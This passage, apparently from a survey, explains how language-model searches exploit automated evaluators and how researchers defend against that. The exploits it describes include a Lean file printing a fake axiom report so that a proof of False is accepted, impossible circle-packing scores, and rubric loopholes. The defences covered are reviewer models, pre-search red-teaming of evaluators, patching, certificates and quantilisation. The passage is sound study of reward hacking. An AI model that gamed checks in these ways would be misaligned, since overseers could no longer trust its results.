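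Bérczi then restricted the function to 26 numbers describing the current stage, with no access to the history of the run. The evaluator also ran the function twice on the same numbers and required the same answer. This check exposes a hidden counter or a random choice, but it doesn't detect whether one of the 26 numbers can serve as a clock by tracking the run's progress. One of them, the total weight of the components created by earlier blow-ups, grows when the simulation keeps blowing up along the same variable. In the final function, a larger total lowers the fourth of the rank's five parts, so the function may have regained some of the information that the restriction was meant to remove.

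Candidates that solve the problem legitimately may also need the information that is withheld to prevent cheating. Bérczi had a good reason to include the record, since genuine methods for removing singularities keep a similar one, and the searches did much better once the function could use such numbers.

### Have a second model read the programs

A reviewer that reads the code can notice exploits that no test anticipated. In the circle-packing searches by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second language model read each program after scoring and decided whether it solved the problem or exploited the scorer. Programs that it flagged could not become parents. The reviewer was the smaller of the two OpenAI models in the experiment, and its work counted towards the same budget of 40 million tokens. Some searches could also consult a database of earlier attempts:

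| Generator | Database | Candidates, with and without reviewer | Best valid score, with and without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | no | 338, 452 | 2.63599, 2.63599 |
| Stronger model | yes | 568, 742 | 2.63110, 2.63599 |
| Smaller model | no | 101, 110 | 2.62721, 2.63586 |
| Smaller model | yes | 87, 90 | 2.61232, 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but this is true only if the impossible scores count against the searches without a reviewer. Once the researchers dropped every score above 3, those searches did as well or better in all four settings, though the differences may be due to chance because each setting had only two runs. A rule like this takes almost no effort. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The rule would miss an exploit that scored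 2.7, which a reviewer might catch.

The paper gives no error rate for the reviewer. Suppose 10% of high-scoring programs are exploits, and a reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of honest programs. The share of exploits then falls from 10% to about 1.2%. This reduction may not last in an evolutionary search, because the exploits the reviewer misses become parents and their descendants are likely to pass too. Using the reviewer only on the final winner avoids this, but by then exploits may have taken over the population.

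A reviewer can also work during training. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini read each program before the program ran. Programs it flagged were not run and received a reward of −0.5. This saves compute, but METR's warning that such training encourages undetected exploits applies here too.

### Attack the evaluator first

People can also look for flaws in the evaluator before the search begins. Jain and colleagues had language-model agents attack their checking software in four separate reviews, and the agents found two defects.

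The first was a rounding error in calculating a design's score, which was a guaranteed docking time. The software used logarithms, and in one test case it gave 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic required 10,001, so the guarantee would have been false. The researchers recalculated all their results exactly, and none changed.

The second was more serious. The software identified the axioms a Lean proof used by reading the messages that Lean printed while compiling the file. But a file can print its own messages, including a fake report that lists only permitted axioms, and the software accepted a proof of False this way. The researchers now get the list of axioms directly from Lean, and they added a test with a false axiom that the software must reject.

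Reviewing an evaluator before the search uses few resources compared with a ruined search, but it tends to find familiar types of flaw. AlphaEvolve's developers gave a model a list of exploits they had already seen and had it criticise each user's evaluator before the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this review caught many common problems, but exploits still often appeared once the search was running.

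### Does patching converge?

Most teams fix an evaluator after each exploit and continue. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed this process from start to finish on circle packing. The initial evaluator lacked essential checks, and the language model searching for packings could propose repairs to it. A second, correct evaluator, which the model could not edit, scored selected packings at intervals. A repair counted only if it made the first evaluator agree with the second on more of the cases where they had differed.

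| Checks in the evaluator | Best score it gave | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid numbers and radii | 35.46 | 0 |
| Also boundaries, and overlaps above 10⁻⁸ | 2.607, before a new exploit | 2.607, then 0 for the exploit |
| Overlaps above 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

After two repairs, the evaluators agreed for the rest of the run. Patching could converge here because a packing has to meet only a few conditions to be valid, and a correct evaluator was available to expose each failure. The researchers could have used that evaluator throughout. The method is meant for tasks where each correct evaluation takes a lot of resources. In those tasks, repeated comparisons gradually make the correct evaluator less useful as a held-out check.

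Patching works less well when the conditions are in ordinary language. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repaired rubrics, the lists of criteria a language model uses to grade answers. After the first repair, a new attack succeeded in 247 of 293 cases. Over successive repairs, the exploits' average lead over honest answers fell from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer still came out ahead on only 33% of the tasks.

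In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well under simulated regulations and turned each loophole it found into a new rule. They found no convergence, as the model moved on to subtler loopholes. Another language model judged the outcomes, so the simulations are only an analogy for evaluators that are ordinary programs.

An evaluator may also be exploitable even if a run shows no visible exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on exploits that are better hidden. Even if a run contains no exploits, a stronger generator may find some.

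The same problem arises when people add harder cases to a set of tests. One of Bérczi's ranking functions passed all 71 test shapes, but GPT-5.2 Pro then found a shape on which it failed. Bérczi added this and other difficult shapes to the tests, and AlphaEvolve found a function that passed all 100. That function is still a conjecture, because it was selected to pass these tests, including the shape on which the earlier function failed.

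### Demand a certificate

Patching rules out known kinds of error, whereas a certificate shows the evaluator why a candidate is correct, so the evaluator does not need a list of possible exploits.

In Jain and colleagues' docking task, a candidate is a rule for firing the thrusters and a function V that measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal. The evaluator checks in exact arithmetic that each step multiplies V by at most some number ρ below 1, so after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. In a typical design ρ is 0.772, so after 38 steps V has fallen to about 0.005% of its starting value, which is close enough to count as docked. This holds for every starting position with V below a stated level.

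A user who leaves the strict certificate check until the end of a search may find that no design passes it. In one experiment, researchers ran an evolutionary search that made random changes and ranked designs by simulated performance, and none of its 10,120 new designs passed the check. In a second search, they reserved half the places among the survivors for certified designs, and 515 of 10,120 passed. They also tried to construct new certificates for 9,399 designs from the first search, but succeeded for only two. The others may still have been safe, since the researchers looked only for certificates of particular forms.

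A certificate requires a theorem that turns a finite check into the desired conclusion, and the theorem applies only to a model of the world. Jain and colleagues' model ignored how thrust changes a spacecraft's position within each one-second step. In a second task, where the spacecraft chases a moving target, they rechecked 12 designs with a more accurate model. All 12 kept a certificate, but the guaranteed distance from the target grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs that had ranked best, and by at most 1.55 for the other six. In simulations with the more accurate model, the six former leaders ended up further from the target than the rest, so the search had partly optimised for the simplification.

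### Select less hard

Where nobody can supply a certificate or list all the flaws, a user can optimize less strongly against the evaluator's scores. The simplest way is to stop before true quality starts to fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Finding that point requires some measurements of true quality, which may be expensive.

Jessica Taylor proposed another method, quantilisation, in *Quantilizers* (2016). The user draws many candidates, keeps the top fraction q by score and picks one of these at random. No candidate is then more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator, so the expected harm from exploits is at most 1/q times what it would be without selection. This bound holds even if the user doesn't know what the exploits look like.

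Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit and always gets a top score, while honest scores follow a normal distribution. From 10,000 candidates, the user gets:

| Selection | Average honest score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 3.9 | 63% |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
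| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |

Best-of-100 also has a 1% chance of returning an exploit, with a slightly lower average score of 2.5. It needs only 100 candidates, so quantilisation gains little over drawing fewer candidates and picking the best.

Quantilisation depends on exploits being rare before selection. If a tenth of the generator's candidates are exploits, they fill the whole top 1%. Evolutionary search also weakens the limit, because each round starts from candidates that earlier rounds selected. Two rounds with q = 1% can make a rare exploit up to 10,000 times as common. The limit also applies to excellent answers, so quantilisation is a poor way to look for a record that only one candidate in a million would set.

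Pessimistic scoring lowers a candidate's score where the evaluator is uncertain. One version uses several scorers and takes the lowest score. If three scorers give one candidate 9, 9 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher average, but this method picks the second because its lowest score is higher. This helps if the scorers give exploits different scores, but it fails if they share a flaw, because an exploit that gets 9 from all three looks safe. It also penalises good candidates that are unusual. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n is also pessimistic, but it works by limiting how far selection can move away from what the generator normally produces. They prove that with suitable settings its results do not get worse as the number of candidates grows, but choosing those settings requires some idea of how large the scorer's errors are.
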